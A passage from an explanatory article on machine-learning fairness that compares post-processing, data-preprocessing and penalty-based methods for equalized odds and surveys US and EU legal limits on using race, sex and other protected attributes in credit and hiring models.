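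Fairness methods still contributed to some of these results. The most accurate underlying model was an ordinary one on two of the five census datasets. On two others, it was a boosted model trained on data preprocessed to remove correlations with race, and on the fifth it came from a training-time fairness method. Extra computing time is one possible reason, since one of the training-time methods took about ten times as long to fit as ordinary boosted trees.

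The finding applies to equalized odds on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and none of their methods penalised a distance between score distributions. They also did not test reweighing, so the weak results of the two data-changing methods are not evidence against it. Group thresholds can close a gap by raising the better-off group's threshold, which makes that group worse off without helping the other.

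### When a penalty is the better choice

A penalty has a clear advantage when a person's group is unknown or can't be used at decision time, because it uses the group only during training. Other methods estimate the group instead, but they depend on a second model being accurate, and some organisations will not want to guess an applicant's race.

Post-processing is also limited by the scores it starts with. The theorem about group thresholds assumes that the scores are nearly optimal, and Cruz and Hardt cite counterexamples by Woodworth and colleagues for cases where they are not. If a simple model ignores a feature that matters mainly for one group, new thresholds cannot recover the lost information. Retraining with a penalty might recover it, but so might using a more flexible model.

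A penalty may also be more useful when several classifiers share a representation. Suppose a hospital trains one image network and several teams build their own classifiers on its internal output. Adjusting one classifier's scores doesn't change the others. A penalty on the shared output could reduce differences for all of them, although each classifier would still need its own test. This is inferred from how the systems work, because the large comparison covered only separate models for tabular data.

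Models with many outputs are harder to post-process because people can no longer be ranked by a single score. A recommender with 1,000 items gives each user 1,000 scores, and matching each item's scores separately across groups can still leave the groups with unequal choices. Chzhen and colleagues note that Le Gouic and colleagues independently derived a similar optimality result that also covers predictions with several components. However, estimating distances between distributions of these predictions takes far more data. A penalty can instead target the final choice, as the mutual-information penalty of Monnier and colleagues does for any number of classes.

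### Legal limits on using group membership

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions. Miroshnikov and colleagues read the act as also barring the direct use of such attributes in training. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, which is close to what quantile matching and group thresholds do. Title VII also covers neutral practices with unequal effects, known as disparate impact. If a plaintiff shows such an effect and the employer shows a business need, the plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*). Federal agencies have retreated from this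 doctrine. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, and civil rights and community groups sued in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Seven agencies also withdrew guidance that had encouraged special credit programmes for underserved communities (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

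The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools. Their developers may use such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough, but they must delete it afterwards. The exception does not allow a system to treat people differently at decision time, which equal-treatment law governs separately. Since December 2012, for example, the Court of Justice's Test-Achats ruling has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums on the basis of sex.
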